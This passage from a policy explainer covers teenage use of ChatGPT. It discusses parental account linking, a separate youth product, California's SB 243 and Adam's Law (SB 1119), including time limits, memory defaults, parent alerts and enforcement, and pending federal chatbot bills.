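If OpenAI required a parent to consent and link accounts before a teenager could start using ChatGPT, many more families could receive ban notices. In the earlier example of 100 teenagers, the number with a linked parent could rise from 16 to as many as 80, the number OpenAI recognizes as teenagers.

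It probably wouldn't reach 80, because some parents would refuse or never get round to it. Their children would have to go without ChatGPT or lie about their age. A girl with an abusive father might need his permission, and he would then receive her safety notifications.

### Build a separate product for younger users

The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that ChatGPT for Teens isn't a separate app or model. OpenAI could instead build a separate tutoring app for 13- to 15-year-olds, with no "Show me the answer" button and no open-ended conversation about their feelings. Parents could then see at a glance which app was on their child's phone.

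In the institute's tests, the teen mental health apps led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, which suggests that a specialist product can have stronger safeguards. But a student who wanted a finished essay could open ordinary ChatGPT instead, so a separate product would also require reliable age checks on ChatGPT. Older teenagers would probably outgrow the separate product quickly.

### What California law requires now

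SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The full text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets three duties towards any user whom the company knows to be a minor:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
- show a clear reminder, at least every three hours during continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
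- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

For users of all ages, a company must have a published protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer people who express such thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027 it must also report each year how often it made those referrals, and the state will post data from the reports. The data won't show how often OpenAI should have made a referral.

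Of the three measures OpenAI introduced in July 2026, only the break reminders overlap with a requirement of SB 243. The law doesn't require ban notices or a parent's switch for Study Mode. OpenAI had already introduced break reminders in August 2025, two months before the governor signed SB 243. OpenAI's reported threshold of 90 minutes' activity within three hours is stricter than the law's three-hour interval.

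OpenAI may not always meet even the legal minimum. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its tests in California, where testers saw no reminder in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. SB 243 doesn't define "continuing" use, so OpenAI could argue that each chat was a separate interaction, and a parent could reply that a teenager who switches chats is still using ChatGPT continuously. OpenAI could also argue that the full three hours had not quite passed.

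Another open question is when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. On the institute's accounts with a stated age of 19, ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. A court might have to decide whether ChatGPT's acknowledgment of a user's age means that OpenAI knows it.

### How California arrived at a stricter law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that same October. Common Sense Media blamed technology companies for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* and promised to try again in 2026.

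Common Sense Media and OpenAI then prepared rival ballot measures for California's voters. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint measure would require companies to use age assurance technology, give parents control over their children's AI use and prohibit advertising aimed at children. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that it would also have required some alerts to parents.

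In March, a coalition of other advocates, including the privacy group EPIC, asked OpenAI to withdraw the compromise. EPIC (2026) argued that the compromise's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules that govern them.

The legislature passed its own bill, SB 1119, on 31 August. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that lawmakers had amended it three days earlier, narrowing when families could sue, among other changes. Altman had reportedly tried to lobby Newsom, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. It is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments.

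OpenAI sent Newsom a letter of support dated 28 August, the same date as the amendments. OpenAI (2026) backed requirements on age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental tools, crisis support and advertising. It did not mention the bill's one-hour and two-hour limits. It defended ChatGPT's memory as "integral" to a safe experience and said further study would provide opportunities to improve key provisions.

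Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September as one of 13 bills on children's safety online. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, another of the bills requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, to under-16s or to keep that age group off their platforms. For chatbots, California chose limits on use instead, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument that teenagers should have access with safeguards.

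### Time limits under Adam's Law

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Most of its rules for teenagers' accounts start on 1 July 2027, so they did not bind OpenAI in December 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and covers everyone under 18.

A company that lets minors use such a chatbot will have to limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. This is much stricter than a break reminder because the chatbot has to stop. A teenager chatting without a pause would reach the session limit half an hour before OpenAI's reported threshold for a reminder. OpenAI will also have to start limiting total time, which quiet hours don't do.

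The limits will change nothing for most teenagers, since OpenAI puts average use at under 15 minutes a day, but they could matter a lot to the heaviest users. In the earlier invented example of 98 light users and two who spent four hours a day, a two-hour daily limit would cut average use by 16%, from 14.6 minutes to 12.2, and the 98 light users would notice no difference.

The law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session begins. If five minutes is enough, a teenager could use up the two hours with only one short pause. The limit also applies separately to the chatbots each company controls, so a teenager could switch to a competitor's chatbot for another two hours.

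Adam's Law similarly requires memory, which carries earlier conversations into later ones, to be off by default unless the user is at least 16 and the company has effective guardrails to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. The institute found memory on by default for teen accounts, so OpenAI will have to turn it off for teenagers under 16 unless a parent chooses otherwise. Companies may still use the information they need to keep a child safe, so OpenAI should be able to keep looking for warning signs across conversations.

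If no parent has linked an account, the time and memory defaults stay locked. Linking now mostly brings a teenager more supervision, but from July 2027 a 15-year-old who wants a third hour will need a linked parent to allow it. More families may therefore link accounts, and more parents could then receive ban notices. The limits also give teenagers another reason to claim to be 18.

OpenAI will have two ways to deal with false ages. It can determine each user's age under California's rules, starting with the age bracket from the operating system or app store. Or it can apply the child protections to everyone and keep the defaults locked until it actually knows a user is an adult. OpenAI is unlikely to choose the second option because it has perhaps 1.1 billion adult users.

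### Alerts to parents under Adam's Law

Under the final text of the new law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify the linked parent, give the teenager a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. OpenAI could therefore comply without telling the parent. This is less strict than some coverage suggested. Lecher reported that companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

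The company must notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on their conversations with the chatbot. This duty applies even without a linked account, but the notice comes too late to prevent the harm.

OpenAI promises linked parents more through its self-harm alert than the law requires. The law also doesn't specifically address crises the company misses, because the duty to respond begins only once the company has determined there is a threat.

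Two rules would improve OpenAI's current system, and OpenAI could also apply them to ban notices. A company does not have to notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does notify a parent.

Adam's Law does not require companies to notify parents when they ban a teenager or when a teenager threatens someone else, so OpenAI's ban notices in California are voluntary. The law does require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to cause others physical or severe emotional harm.

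| Measure | SB 243, in force | Adam's Law, from July 2027 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a ban | Not required | Not required | Promised to linked parents |
| Alert about self-harm | Not required | Linked parent or direct access to a crisis line | Promised to linked parents |
| Break reminders | At least every three hours of continuing use | Required, with no set interval | Reported threshold of 90 minutes within three hours |
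| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None; quiet hours block set times |
| Parent's Study Mode switch | Not required | Not required | Available to linked parents |

The law may also affect what parents can see. Once a company has notified a parent about an imminent risk of self-harm, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Parents can still request a child's personal information under California's existing privacy act. The law creates no new right to a transcript, but if OpenAI's support staff refuse to provide one, a California family might be able to seek it under that act.

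### Enforcement, and a gap in early 2027

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children could owe $50 million, which gives even large companies a reason to check that their limits work.

Adam's Law will give families a narrower right to sue than SB 243 does. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law requires actual harm to a child, counts emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress, and sets no minimum payment, so a missing break reminder would rarely be worth a lawsuit.

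Adam's Law also requires independent audits, which is part of what the institute has asked for. But ChatGPT's first audit isn't due until 1 January 2029, and teenagers can keep using the chatbot in the meantime. The public will get only a high-level summary of the results.

Adam's Law, as written, leaves no California chatbot law requiring break reminders for minors during the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour break reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement duties do not begin until 1 July 2027. OpenAI can keep showing the reminders, and stopping would be hard to reconcile with its promise to put teenagers' safety first.

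### Bills in Congress

A federal law could set one national standard, but by August 2026 the House and Senate were pursuing different versions. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills in June, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure put the package's future in doubt. In early August a Senate committee advanced four proposals aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

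Senators have also introduced bills on chatbots, which would bind OpenAI only if they became law. The SAFE KIDS Act, proposed in June by John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would set federal rules for chatbot companies on children's safety, privacy and parents' powers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots for* (2026).

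By August 2026, state lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. OpenAI could avoid some of these problems by giving every American teenager the protections California requires, but its letter to Newsom did not say whether it would. If it applies the time limits only in California, a 14-year-old there will have a two-hour limit from July 2027, while one in Nevada may have none.
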